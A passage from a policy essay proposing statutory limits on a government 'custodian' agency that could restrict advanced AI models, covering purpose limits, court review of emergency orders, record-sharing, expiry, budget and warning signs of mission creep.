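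Michael defended export controls partly by citing earlier limits on encryption. That precedent is awkward because the government, which once treated strong encryption as a munition, had relaxed most of its controls by 2000 after court challenges and growing foreign competition. Leicht considers this a rare case of a modern state failing to control a technology, because encryption was too hard to contain. He expects AI to be easier to control, since it depends on large data centres, and warns that governments could use the most advanced AI to monitor everyone else's. If he is right, an agency that exceeds its mandate might not lose control as the technology spreads, so the law has to set the limits from the start.

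### Limits for an AI custodian

Rasser proposes a review agency set up by statute, with new emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. To those who object that politicians or companies would capture it anyway, he replies that in June one company's unverified claims already influenced a decision affecting everyone. A new agency would be an improvement only if its powers replaced the existing ones. If Congress limited the custodian but left the Commerce Department free to issue export-control letters, officials could use the letters whenever the custodian's rules were inconvenient. The law should therefore make the custodian's procedure the only way to restrict a model because of a listed capability.

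The other limits follow from the records above:

- **Purpose.** The law names the capabilities and has no clause for "other national security risks". Each order must state which capability a test found, how the model scored, and why a narrower remedy wouldn't work.
- **Courts.** The custodian can act at once in an emergency, but its order lapses after ten days unless a judge renews it. A lawyer with a security clearance argues against the government in any secret hearing. The June order lasted 18 days, so it would have needed a judge's approval to continue.
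- **Information.** Other agencies can't use the custodian's records, except as evidence of a short list of serious crimes. Companies will report accidents more readily if a report can't become evidence in an unrelated case.
- **Expiry.** The power to refuse a licence expires after three years, while notice and inspection last longer. If Congress fails to agree on a renewal, the custodian can then still see new dangers.
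- **Budget.** Congress funds the custodian separately, so that it doesn't depend on companies or on a department that wants the models for its own work.

The ten days and three years are illustrative. A short deadline protects companies from an open-ended order, but a judge needs time to understand a classified hacking test. These limits also weaken security, because if a new kind of danger appears that isn't on the list, officials will have to ask Congress for authority, which could take months. A drafter could allow one temporary addition to the list, lasting 90 days without renewal, to give Congress time to decide.

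### Signs that a custodian is leaving its mandate

Officials rarely announce that they are going beyond their mandate, but several signs would show up in published orders, court records and yearly counts:

- Orders mention a company's attitude or lack of cooperation and don't identify a listed capability.
- Other agencies start cases with information that only the custodian could have collected.
- Officials renew emergency orders repeatedly, or withdraw them just before a judge can rule.
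- A secret opinion gives an ordinary word, such as "relevant" or "capable", a meaning its readers wouldn't expect.
- The custodian asks for more records after a model has passed every test.

An increase in inspections is harder to interpret. Suppose the custodian inspects 15 models in its first year and finds that six have dangerous hacking abilities. Two years later it inspects 60. If 24 of those are dangerous, the proportion hasn't changed, and the custodian is probably inspecting more models because the capability has spread. If it still finds only six, it has inspected 54 harmless models instead of nine. There may be a good explanation, such as a rise in smaller models that are hard to assess in advance, but the custodian should have to give it publicly before Congress renews its powers.
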